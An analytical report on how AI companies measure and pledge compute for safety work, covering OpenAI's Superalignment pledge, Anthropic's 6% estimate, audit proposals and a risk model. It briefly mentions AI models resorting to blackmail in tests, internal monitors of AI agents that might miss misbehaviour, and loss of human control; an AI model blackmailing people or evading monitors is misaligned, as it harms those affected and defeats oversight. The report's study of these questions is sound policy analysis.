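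The study compares finished models, so it cannot show how much of RLHF's effect on any one model was capability. A test's relation to capability can also change. TruthfulQA scores barely improved with the size of GPT-3 but tracked capability closely among the newer models, although Ren and colleagues used a multiple-choice version. They also found that chat models were worse than models fresh from pretraining at estimating how likely they were to be right, with calibration errors 11.5% larger on average. Post-training that makes a model more pleasant to use can apparently make these estimates less reliable.

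### Dividing one training run

When one reinforcement learning run serves several goals, there is no natural way to divide its FLOP among them. Even a single answer can serve more than one goal. In Sun and colleagues' method, the reward for an answer to a harmful request is the sum of four scores, for recognising the danger, avoiding harmful content, being consistent and offering useful advice.

Suppose a run uses 100 units of compute, including generation, scoring and updates. Coding problems take 70 units, ordinary requests for help take 20 and harmful requests take 10.

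A company could divide the run's compute according to why it included each kind of prompt. If only harmlessness counts as alignment, the share is 10%. If alignment means being helpful, honest and harmless, as it did for Ouyang and colleagues, the share is 30%. These records are easy to keep, but outsiders have to trust the company's labels. Anthropic's published safety share also depends on how it labels mixed work. Supporting work is also hard to classify. InstructGPT's pretraining text taught the model nothing about alignment, yet OpenAI added it only because RLHF had damaged the model.

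Dividing the run by effect means measuring what each part achieved. The developer could repeat the run three times, leaving out a different kind of prompt each time. This would take 30 + 80 + 90 = 200 units, twice as much as the original run. Suppose the tests attribute to safety a tenth of the benefit from the ordinary requests and all of the benefit from the harmful ones. Safety's share is then 2% + 10% = 12%. A different choice of tests could change this share a great deal, as the correlations above suggest, and so could a different starting point. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, training on reasoned refusals cut the model's rate of harmful answers from 60.4% to 30.8%. But the rate was 16.7% before the model's reasoning training, so the two stages together left it less safe than it began.

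The remaining option is to count only the compute that a developer interested only in profit would not have used. Such a developer would still train on the coding problems, the ordinary requests and some of the harmful requests, because few customers want an assistant that insults people or helps them commit crimes. If it would have used 6 of the 10 units anyway, the alignment share is 4%.

| Rule | Coding (70 units) | Ordinary requests (20) | Harmful requests (10) | Alignment share |
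|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose, harmlessness only | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10% |
| Purpose, helpful, honest and harmless | 0 | 20 | 10 | 30% |
| Measured effect | 0 | 2 | 10 | 12% |
| Beyond what the company would have spent anyway | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4% |

Counting only the extra spending comes closest to showing what a company gives up for safety, but nobody can observe what the company would otherwise have done. The share would also fall if customers or regulators started to demand safer models, because more of the same training would become ordinary business even though the company was doing just as much. Classifying spending by its purpose is far easier, but companies can also exploit it far more easily. A company that relabelled its ordinary requests as alignment would raise its share from 10% to 30% without changing anything in the run.

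## What have AI companies promised and disclosed about compute for safety?

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of its computing power to research on aligning future AI systems. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that safety work had taken about 6% of its R&D compute in one week of July. Neither figure is a good measure of the compute used for RLHF or Constitutional AI. OpenAI's promise was for research beyond its existing work on products such as ChatGPT, and under its counting rule Anthropic probably classed most production training as capabilities work.

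### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the compute it had "secured to date" to working out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It would use this compute over four years, and hoped to solve the core technical problems in that time. Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike would lead a new team, called Superalignment, to do the work.

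The team would need so many chips because its research plan involved training and running a lot of models. OpenAI wanted to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, and then run it on a vast scale. The team would use AI systems to help judge answers that people find hard to judge, and would search automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of trouble inside a model. It would also train misaligned models on purpose, to check whether its tests caught them.

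The plan did not include RLHF for current products. OpenAI named RLHF among the techniques that would stop working, because it relies on people's ability to supervise the model, and described the new team's work as additional to its existing safety work on models like ChatGPT. Product training might still have counted toward the 20% if it used a method that began in the Superalignment team, because OpenAI expected many teams to contribute, including by scaling new methods up to deployment.

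The wording left the size of the promise unclear. "Secured to date" seems to limit it to compute secured by July 2023, although that could include chips OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. The South China Morning Post omitted "to date" and reported the pledge as 20% of the compute that OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include later purchases. The schedule was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, quotes a person familiar with the team who said that nobody ever told the team how to calculate the amount. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each, or 1% to 2% for three years and most of the commitment in the fourth.

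These readings differ greatly. Suppose the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023 could supply 100 units a year, and its total supply then tripled every year, about as fast as its compute spending has grown recently. Over four years, OpenAI would have a total of 4,000 units.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total | Share of all compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
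| 20% of the 2023 base each year | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 base each year | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 2% of the 2023 base for three years, then the rest | 2 | 2 | 2 | 14 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20% of all compute as the supply grows | 20 | 60 | 180 | 540 | 800 | 20% |

The researchers would get 40 times as much compute under the most generous reading as under the least generous ones. Even under the first reading, which many people would take as the plain meaning, they would get only 2% of what a fast-growing company would use over the period.

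### What the team received

OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, ten months after announcing it. Sutskever and Leike had just resigned, and the company moved the remaining staff of about 25 to other groups. About six people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never received anything close to 20% of the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023.

By their account, the team got far less through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. Researchers could also ask for extra chips between reviews, but OpenAI's leadership routinely turned down the team's requests. The team published experiments in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

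The sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive and then lost influence as Altman returned. Another said the team had been short of compute from the start. All of them spoke anonymously, for fear of losing their jobs or their shares in the company. Leike wrote publicly when he left that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", which supports the reports of a shortage but not any particular percentage.

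daily.dev's short summary of a New Yorker investigation, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, gives a lower and more exact figure for the team's allocation, 1% to 2% of compute. If the New Yorker's sources meant OpenAI's total compute at the time, which had presumably grown since July 2023, the team received a somewhat larger share of the July 2023 compute on which the pledge was based.

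OpenAI clearly broke its promise to the Superalignment team if the promise meant 20% from the first year, as most outsiders would have understood it. An allocation of 1% or 2% was on schedule if the promise left most of the compute to the fourth year. That defence is hard to accept from a company that closed the team with more than three years left, but it has some merit, since OpenAI had said that other teams would contribute. Kahn's sources knew how much compute the Superalignment team received, but may not have known how much the rest of OpenAI used on the same problem.

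OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike's criticism in public. They thanked Leike, wrote that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model, and called for "rigorous testing" and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn reports nothing in their reply about the 20%. He interprets the reply as a shift towards testing models under development and away from theoretical work on future ones. Such testing is much harder to separate from product development than a dedicated research team's work, so a pledge of compute for it would be harder to check.

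The four years do not end until July 2027. ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' policies, lists the 20% commitment in an entry on OpenAI's safety standards. ConductAtlas notes that the OpenAI document does not specify how to measure the compute, what period the commitment covers or how anyone would verify it. A third-party tracker is weak evidence of what OpenAI now intends, but Kahn's source described the same gaps in 2024.

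When OpenAI announced a grant to outside researchers, it argued that companies like itself are in a unique position to do alignment research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute. If so, the amount of compute they set aside for safety matters more, because outsiders can't easily make up for a shortfall.

### Anthropic's 6%

Anthropic's figure is an estimate of what the company had already done, so it is more useful than a pledge. Anthropic published it on 17 September 2026, days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down together. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) reports two reasons for tracking compute. How a developer divides its compute shows where it is concentrating its efforts, and Anthropic considers compute one of the easiest inputs to AI research to verify.

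The estimate is a share of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, which excludes compute for serving customers. Most of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of the year went to R&D, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026). If R&D took 65% of the total, 6% of R&D compute was about 4% of all compute, or roughly $13 million a week at the average rate for those six months.

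According to IT之家, Anthropic calls the 6% conservative because it did not count work that improves both safety and capabilities as safety research, and because it left out a separate pool of compute for safety classifiers, the models that check for misuse.

Counting the classifiers could change estimates of how much compute a company devotes to safety. Dean and Larsen illustrate their disclosure proposal with invented figures, in which R&D without capability benefits takes 4% of a company's compute, other R&D takes 64%, and safeguard classifiers take another 4%. The safety share of R&D compute in that example is 5.9%, close to Anthropic's. But the classifiers use as much compute as the safety research, so the company devotes twice as much compute to safety as the R&D share suggests. The ratio of classifier compute to safety research compute could be quite different at Anthropic.

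A single week is also a small sample, and the safety share can change even when the amount of safety work doesn't. Suppose safety work uses 6 units of compute every week, out of an average total of 100. If a large training run adds 50 units, the safety share falls to 4%. If a run ends and its chips stand idle, so that total use drops to 60 units, the share rises to 10%.

Safety's share of compute could understate its share of researchers if, as Anthropic cautions more broadly, safety research tends to need less compute than frontier training. For example, if a fifth of a company's researchers work on safety and each uses a quarter as much compute as a colleague in capabilities research, safety takes 5 units of compute for every 80 that go to capabilities, or 5.9% of the total. A share of about 6% could therefore mean that 20% of the researchers work on safety, or only 6% if everyone uses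 the same amount of compute.

This caveat may apply less in the future than it does in 2026. OpenAI asked for 20% because it expected AI systems to do much of the alignment research, and that kind of research can use as many chips as a company is willing to supply. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. If safety research changes in the same way, its low need for compute will become a less convincing explanation for a low share.

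### The 12% figure

Press accounts conflict on a second percentage that Anthropic published. IT之家 reports that safety research used about 12% of the compute within AI-driven R&D, the part of the work that AI systems lead. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (박정환, 2026), a detailed summary in Korean, describes the figure the same way. EconoTimes instead reports that AI-driven R&D used 12% of all R&D compute, which would make the figure a measure of automation rather than safety.

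The first version is more likely to be right. The two accounts that support it appeared within a day of Anthropic's post, while EconoTimes published its short article more than five weeks later. 박정환 also describes the whole measure as the share of compute that goes to safety research, and a second safety share would fit that description. The EconoTimes version is still possible, because the article reports that Anthropic discussed limiting the share of compute available to AI research agents, and setting such a limit would require knowing the current share.

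On the first version, AI-driven work can use at most half of R&D compute, though Anthropic is not reported to have given this bound. It holds because safety takes 12% of the compute for AI-driven work, and that amount cannot exceed the 6% of all R&D compute that goes to safety. If AI-driven work used 25% of R&D compute, its safety portion would be 3% of the total. The other 3% would come from the remaining 75%, where safety's share would be only 4%, a third of its share of AI-driven work. One possible reason for such a gap is that people still direct the biggest training runs, which are mostly capabilities work.

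None of this follows from EconoTimes's version, in which AI-driven work would use twice as much compute as safety work. The AI-driven work could then include all of the safety work or none of it.

### Where RLHF and constitutional training would fall

Under Anthropic's rule for mixed-purpose work, a production run of reinforcement learning would not count as safety research, because it improves Claude's coding as well as its conduct. The same would probably apply to constitutional training on its own, since the constitution also covers how to be useful.

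This is an inference from the rule. Neither IT之家 nor EconoTimes mentions RLHF or Constitutional AI in its report of the figures, and the classification could have been more detailed than their accounts suggest. For example, Anthropic might have counted a separate run of refusal training as safety work.

Work with the same documents could count as safety research at first and product development later. Anthropic's researchers tested whether documents about the constitution made a model less likely to resort to blackmail, which is safety research by most definitions. The company also trained a commercial Claude model on such documents as part of building a better product.

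The published figures allow only an illustration of how much the 6% would rise if Anthropic included preference and constitutional training. This one assumes that final training runs take a tenth of R&D compute, roughly as at OpenAI in 2024, that half of that goes to post-training, and that prompts about general behaviour take 18% of post-training compute, as in the estimate for DeepSeek-R1. Under these assumptions, this training would use 0.9% of R&D compute in production, raising the safety share from 6% to 6.9%.

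Experiments could add much more. If the company divided all its R&D compute in the same proportions, preference and constitutional training would take 9%, bringing the combined share to as much as 15%. But some of those experiments may already be counted in the 6%, and much of the general training would concern things like writing style, which few people would call safety. So leaving RLHF out could make almost no difference to Anthropic's figure or cut it by more than half.

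### Comparing companies

Anthropic's 6% and the 1% to 2% reported for OpenAI's team do not show that Anthropic devotes a several times larger share of its compute to safety than OpenAI does.

| Figure | What it covers | Share of what | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 20% | Research on aligning superintelligent AI | Compute secured by July 2023 | Public pledge |
| OpenAI, 1–2% | One team, 2023–24 | "Compute", without further detail | Press investigation, in summary |
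| Anthropic, 6% | Safety research across the company, one week of July 2026 | AI R&D compute | Company estimate |
| Anthropic, 12% | Probably safety research within AI-driven R&D, same week | AI-driven R&D compute | Company estimate |

Anthropic's figure falls to about 4% when converted to a share of all compute, and it covers everyone at the company who does safety research. OpenAI's figure covers about 25 people and excludes other staff who worked on the safety of its current models. The two figures are also separated by three years of rapid growth. OpenAI's figure would have been higher if the company had counted as broadly as Anthropic did, but nobody outside OpenAI can estimate by how much.

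박정환 writes that before Anthropic's post, outsiders had no way to find out how much of their resources frontier companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, put into safety research. Anthropic described its methods in detail so that other developers could make the same measurements. But IT之家 reports that Anthropic still calls the methods prototypes, and that comparing laboratories will require a common method and independent verification.

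According to 박정환, an outside check of the compute figure would require the company to publish its category definitions along with the numbers, and someone independent to rerun the workload classifier on a random sample of the workloads. Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several organisations and give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Until they report, the 6% depends on the company's own labels. Anthropic also expects its numbers to change if AI companies agree to slow down, which would make the July figure a baseline for later comparisons.

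### Staff, papers, grants and oversight

Alignment spending can also be measured by headcount, but the history of OpenAI's Superalignment team shows the weaknesses of that measure. The team's staff of about 25 was a real and expensive commitment, but the headcount didn't show that they couldn't get the chips they asked for. After the team closed, a count of OpenAI's alignment staff could have stayed the same or fallen to zero, depending on whether the company still labeled the researchers it moved as alignment staff.

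Counting publications has a similar problem. The team's paper on weak models supervising strong ones would add one to OpenAI's total, but the total wouldn't reflect the experiments that the team lacked the compute to run. OpenAI had at least promised to share the results of this work widely. A count of papers would be an even worse guide for a company that keeps its safety research private to protect security or trade secrets.

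Grants are easy to verify but small. OpenAI announced $7.5 million for The Alignment Project, a fund created by the UK government's AI Security Institute. OpenAI describes the fund as one of the largest dedicated to independent alignment research. The grant equals about 0.015% of the $50 billion OpenAI expects to spend on compute in 2026. It may matter a great deal to the researchers who receive it, but it provides almost no evidence of how OpenAI divides its own resources.

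Safety work can also be measured by what it does. Along with its compute figures, Anthropic published data on its monitoring of the AI agents that work inside the company. About 30,000 of these agents were active at once on its most widely used platform, and monitors covered all of their actions, according to 박정환. IT之家 reports that one system checks actions before they happen. In August 2026, it blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or over 20,000. A second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. Around 50 of the most serious go to human reviewers.

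If a reviewer spent half an hour on each of those 50 transcripts, the week's reading would take 25 hours and almost no compute. A compute share would therefore miss this work, though it may be the step most likely to reveal a new kind of misbehaviour. The oversight figures are also ambiguous, because a monitor blocks few actions both when the agents behave well and when it fails to detect that they don't. 박정환 writes that to distinguish the two cases, outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch misbehaviour that the company already knows about, and independent testers would have to try to get past them.

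## Could a share of compute be defined, checked and set as a target?

A company can report a safety share that outsiders can check only if everyone agrees on what counts as safety and what total to divide it by. An invented company shows how much depends on those choices. In a year, it uses 100 units of compute:

| Use | Units |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 36 |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4 |
| Final pretraining | 5 |
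| Final reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 2 |
| Final RLHF and constitutional training | 0.5 |
| Experiments on alignment training | 2 |
| Research that serves only safety | 3 |
| Other experiments | 47.5 |

Everything below the first two lines is R&D, which comes to 60 units, and the final training runs take 7.5 of those. The company could defend any of these figures as its spending on alignment or safety:

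| What counts | Units | Divided by | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF and constitutional training | 0.5 | All compute | 0.5% |
| Safety-only research | 3 | R&D | 5% |
| RLHF and constitutional training | 0.5 | Final training runs | 6.7% |
| Both of these, plus experiments on alignment training | 5.5 | R&D | 9.2% |
| The same, plus safeguard classifiers | 9.5 | All compute | 9.5% |

The highest figure is 19 times the lowest, and even similar figures can cover different work. The 6.7% would not change if the company closed its safety research group, and the 5% would hardly change if it stopped doing RLHF. The work covered by Anthropic's published 6% is closest to that covered by the 5%.

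*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) notes that regulators like to measure compute because it correlates with capabilities and risks, and because outsiders can verify it early in a model's development. Those reasons apply to a training run's total compute. A safety share also depends on what the compute was for, which is harder to observe. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, cites work showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one. Telling safety research from capabilities research is harder, and good safety research can also make models more capable.

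### Logging and auditing

In November 2026, Dean and Larsen worked out a way to log, sort, publish and audit a company's compute, which they call Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures.

The company would first log every job on its chips, with the GPU-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would also include the code, the datasets and links to any AI agents that helped launch them. For a model answering requests, it would include the number of tokens, whether the output is later used in training, and the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

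AI classifiers and human reviewers would then sort the jobs. Any job that improves capabilities would count as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This covers experiments on algorithms and data, training more capable models, and using AI inside the company to help with either. Switched-off or idle chips would go into a separate category.

Dean and Larsen suggest publishing the results every two weeks, along with the method, the likely error and short descriptions of about 30 projects that the company classed as non-capabilities work. The company would choose these projects at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to its compute. If a tenth of the compute in that category belonged under capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one misclassified project about 96% of the time, though someone would still have to recognise it from the description.

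Companies would first make the disclosure in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, California's law on frontier AI. Dean and Larsen want it moved as soon as possible to documents in which false statements carry real liability, such as financial disclosures.

An outside auditor would check each disclosure. According to Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026), the auditor has to confirm that the company divides its visible compute as it claims and that it has no hidden compute. Hidden compute may be easier to find because chip manufacturing is concentrated. A single company makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so an auditor has few sources of supply to trace. The same document warns that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

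Companies do not yet keep the records that such an audit would need. Gan points out that Anthropic treats its compute as one pool, which it assesses "on a total basis rather than by individual workload", and that its 6% estimate relied on best-effort labels. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for independent auditors to check how they monitor their models but does not set an amount of compute for safety research.

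Accuracy is another problem. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to get around it. They think extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error would be larger than the 4% that goes to all non-capabilities R&D in their example disclosure. An audit that accurate could detect a cut in capabilities R&D from 64% of a company's compute to 30%, but not a rise in safety research from 4% to 6%.

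The proposal's main purpose is to limit capabilities work. In a second example, Dean and Larsen cut capabilities R&D from 64% of compute to 19% and raise the share for customers from 19% to 51%. Safeguard classifiers and non-capabilities R&D each rise to 11%. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capabilities compute from January 2027 would delay by a year an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve their own successors. They say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

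Their example shows why a safety share of R&D is a poor target on its own. Non-capabilities work rises from 5.9% to 37% of R&D. But if the company had kept that work at 4% of all compute and given the difference to customers, the work's share of R&D would still have risen to 17% without any additional safety research.

### How the definitions treat RLHF

Under Dean and Larsen's rule, most RLHF would count as capabilities work, because it makes a model better at following instructions and they list training more capable AIs as a central case of such work. Their records would also split each RLHF run between two categories, because they count rollouts as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents.

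A separate run that teaches a model only to refuse dangerous requests is harder to classify. Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute as having "any positive capabilities effects", but describe non-capabilities R&D as having "minimal" capabilities effects. A refusal run that made the model slightly better at understanding requests would therefore count as capabilities compute, but might also count as non-capabilities R&D. They don't think the exact line matters much, as long as companies can't use it to do work with large benefits for capabilities.

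Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, offer a more detailed definition for the same purpose. They want limits on capabilities activities to slow AI progress substantially, even if companies change or redescribe their work to avoid the limits. They also want reasonable experts to mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

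The simplest definition that meets these conditions would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield prefer a narrower one because it lets companies use their remaining compute to improve safety and lets them keep serving the public, which spreads both power and information about what the models can do. Their exemptions include "narrow safety activities" and "narrow product development". If these prove too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping one or both.

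In doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities work (a false positive) than exempt work that speeds up AI progress (a false negative). This makes sense for a cap, because a false positive restricts the company somewhat, while a false negative can make the cap ineffective. By this reasoning, a production run that mixes coding, helpfulness and harmlessness would count as capabilities work, and only a separate run of safety training would have a good case for exemption.

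The same preference makes the definition less suitable for measuring alignment effort. If the invented company's auditor counted everything except safety-only research as capabilities work, the safety share would be 5% of R&D. Including the experiments on alignment training would raise it to 8.3%. The lower figure is a reasonable minimum, but it would not change if the company doubled or abandoned its alignment training.

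Westover and Sheffield also treat activities that use little compute as negligible. That works for capping compute, but not for judging safety. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, little more than one GPU-hour of refusal training greatly changed both a model's safety and its reasoning.

A strict cap could also discourage some alignment work. Suppose the invented company may use only 15 units for capabilities. RLHF and the experiments on alignment training would together use 2.5 of those units, a sixth of the allowance, leaving less for pretraining. The company would probably keep the final RLHF run, which takes little compute and which customers want, but it might well cut the experiments.

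Any definition will also need updating. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, describes how quickly pretraining compute became outdated as a measure. When the European Union drafted its AI Act, pretraining made up 90% to 99% of training compute and was a reasonable guide to a model's abilities. Developers have since come to rely on reasoning training, synthetic data, and distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. A definition of safety compute based on today's RLHF could become outdated too.

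### Proposed targets

Leicht (2026) writes in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that no one knows what pacing AI development would mean in practice, and that policymakers will later adopt a flawed version if nobody works out the details now. A single percentage is easy to write into a law or a pledge, which makes it both attractive and risky.

The best-known target comes from Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, who argued in *Science* in 2024 that at least a third of AI R&D budgets should go to safety and ethical use. The target is for money, not compute, so salaries count towards it. If a company spends $100 million on R&D compute and $35 million on research staff, a third of the total is $45 million. If half of the staff budget goes to safety, the company can meet the target by spending $27.5 million of its compute budget on safety, which is less than a third of it. The target also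 includes ethical use, which is broader than alignment.

In *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, the pseudonymous forum writer ptd (2026) proposes a lower target, 25% of compute, by analogy with nuclear power. According to ptd, safety often accounts for at least 20% to 30% of a nuclear plant's capital cost, and the target is the midpoint of that range. The commitment would take effect when models reached 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-6 Astra scores 169. The percentage would then rise as models improved.

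The choice of 205 appears to come from comparing two disasters. The post puts the damage from Chernobyl at $700 billion and the damage from the worst AI attack so far, a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, at $3 billion to $6 billion. It assumes that danger doubles with every 5 points on the index. Going from 169 to 205 would then multiply the danger by about 147, which scales the Binance losses up to roughly $440 billion to $880 billion. ptd calls this assumption heavily simplified and inaccurate, and says that 25% is obviously not enough. The argument for 25% is that companies might agree to it, which would set a precedent for stricter rules.

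The analogy with nuclear plants has another weakness. A plant's safety budget pays for equipment and procedures that protect that plant. The closest equivalent in AI is monitoring models in use, not research on aligning future ones. If ptd's comparison supports any target, that target includes safeguard classifiers.

Applied to the invented company, the targets differ a good deal:

| Target | Units required | Units the company has now |
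|---|---|---|
| A third of R&D, if applied to compute | 20 | 3 to 5.5 |
| 25% of R&D compute | 15 | 3 to 5.5 |
| 25% of all compute | 25 | 3 to 9.5 |
| Non-capabilities R&D in Dean and Larsen's second example (11% of all compute) | 11 | 3 to 5 |

The company would have to increase its safety work about eightfold to reach 25% of all compute on the narrowest count, but less than threefold on the broadest. The choice of definition therefore matters as much as the choice of percentage. A company under pressure to reach a target may also find it easier to relabel existing work than to do more, which is the main reason to settle the categories and the audit first.

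### What would a larger share buy?

None of these targets is based on an estimate of how much risk a given share of compute would remove. Gan built an economic model that links that share to risk. It covers an 18-month period in which AI goes from automating programming to surpassing the best human experts. A single company starts by using 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers. Its total compute doubles every six months.

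Gan assumes a 75% probability that people lose control of AI during this period if nothing changes. That figure comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and is not estimated from data. Gan also runs the model with 25%.

In the model, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge, S, which reduces all later danger by the factor e^(−S). The knowledge gained each month depends on the safety share of compute, s:

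monthly gain = σ × ( ½ + ½ √(s / 5%) )

Here σ is the gain from learning at the starting safety share of 5%. Half of that learning needs no dedicated compute, because a company also learns from studying the models it has deployed. The other half depends on dedicated compute, with diminishing returns, so doubling the safety share to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

The danger builds up with every month that a model of a given capability is in use, and each advance in capability adds more, however long the advance takes. The total over the whole period is the cumulative hazard, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A probability of 75% corresponds to an H of 1.39.

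Gan then asks what a regulator could achieve if customers gave up 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months. Customers' share of compute could fall from 45% to 35.2%, a proportionally larger cut, because the last units of compute are worth less to them than the first. Safety's share would rise to 14.8%, and capabilities research would keep its 50%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 58%, with no delay in progress.

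Timing matters almost as much as the amount. In the best schedule Gan found for the same loss of services, more than a third of all compute goes to safety at the beginning, and the share returns to 5% halfway through the rise in capability. The probability then falls to 51%. On the lower assumption, the same approach cuts it from 25% to 14%. Knowledge gained early protects against more of the later danger, and customers lose less when compute goes to safety early because models are still relatively weak. A fixed annual target would miss much of this benefit.

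The results depend heavily on how much safety research achieves per unit of compute. The table uses a rule that keeps safety's share at 14.5%. Gan held the underlying dangers fixed and changed only the productivity of safety research, so the risk without the rule changes too.

| Productivity of safety research | Catastrophe with safety at 5% | Catastrophe with safety at 14.5% |
|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the baseline | 97.9% | 96.8% |
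| Half the baseline | 93.5% | 88.4% |
| Baseline | 75.0% | 58.1% |
| 1.5 times the baseline | 51.1% | 30.7% |

The same increase in safety's share of compute reduces risk by 20 percentage points in the last row and by about 1 in the first. Two companies that both report a 14.5% share could therefore differ greatly in how much safer they are making their models. These probabilities follow from the assumptions and are not forecasts.

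Gan also considers safety work that advances capabilities, as RLHF does, with each unit of safety compute speeding up capabilities research by the same amount as 0.2 units spent on it directly. The regulator has to choose fixed shares before knowing whether this effect exists. The chosen rule comes within 0.15 points of the best fixed rule a fully informed regulator could have picked if there is no such effect, but falls up to 5.9 points short if there is.

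When safety research also advances capabilities, shifting compute to it from capabilities research causes less delay and harms customers less, so the regulator could ask for a larger safety share. The gap arises because an uninformed regulator doesn't know to do this. In this model, knowing whether safety work has such a side effect is worth more than knowing how productive it is.

That result supports recording mixed-purpose work separately. Dean and Larsen's rule counts all such work as capabilities, which protects a cap but hides what Gan's regulator would most want to know. A disclosure could give separate figures for capabilities, safety and mixed-purpose work, which readers could combine as they choose.

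A safety target also leaves open where the extra compute should come from. In Gan's baseline, it is better to take it from customers if they could use all the compute freed when the most capable model is finished, and otherwise from capabilities research. But when research takes more than 64% of all compute, cutting research is always better. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. That 73% includes free users and the company's own use of its models, so the share for research could still be below 64%.

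Among other simplifications, the model has only one company, which faces a deadline instead of competitors, and assumes that the danger ends after 18 months. If the danger continues at full strength after that, the 14.5% rule lowers the probability of catastrophe only from 99.98% to 99.25%.

### Does better alignment need more compute?

A compute target rewards a company for using chips whether or not it needs them. By the counts given earlier, a developer that replaces PPO with DPO cuts its compute from 20N to 8N per token, which also lowers its alignment share. Monitoring has the same problem on a larger scale. According to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*), OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead.

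Suppose the invented company added monitoring equal to 20% of its R&D compute, or 12 units. Its total would rise to 112 units, and its broadest safety share would rise from 9.5% to 19%. If its engineers then halved the compute needed for the same monitoring, the share would fall to 15%. The company would be just as safe and would have 6 units to use elsewhere, but it would look less committed to safety, so a 19% target would give it a reason to keep the less efficient version.

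Some valuable safety research needs few chips, as Anthropic pointed out when it published its own share. A company can't expect to triple the results of this work by tripling its compute.

The computer scientist Boaz Barak makes the best case for expecting alignment to use more compute, in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026). Barak thinks models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not quickly enough for the higher stakes, and doubts that one clever idea will close the gap. Barak argues that researchers need effective ways to turn more compute into models that follow people's intentions, are honest, and can be monitored even in very large groups, and expects this to take many rounds of experiments. AI can help, but companies are already giving models riskier work, so they can't wait for AI to solve the problem.

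There is already some evidence that compute can replace some human work. Barak argues that AI has passed the level at which human supervision alone could keep it safe, and that alignment has kept improving because models can monitor other models. Without that monitoring, progress might have stalled as RLHF reached its limits. As models take over more of the supervision, compute will make up more of the cost of alignment, so a compute share will leave out less of that cost.

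This is a good reason for a company to keep plenty of chips available for alignment research. Without them, a safety team can be refused the compute it asks for, as OpenAI's Superalignment team routinely was by the company's leadership. The same reason is a weaker argument for a fixed percentage. Barak says that researchers need to find ways to use compute productively, which suggests that they don't yet have enough productive uses for it. Reserving a minimum for safety teams, but letting them leave it unused, would avoid rewarding waste. An auditor would then check whether the teams could get the chips they asked for, as well as how many they used.

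### Judging results instead

A rule could depend on what safety work achieves. Kaplan recounts that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements. A company would promise not to cross each limit until it had reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring its models, however little compute that took. A company that had used a quarter of its chips for safety work would still have to wait if it hadn't reached the milestone.

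Companies can measure pretraining loss precisely, and Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in December. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it can't measure the effects of RLHF or constitutional training, good or bad. The milestone would have to cover those effects, and is much harder to define than the limit. It would also have to avoid the many safety tests that Ren and colleagues found mostly track general capability.

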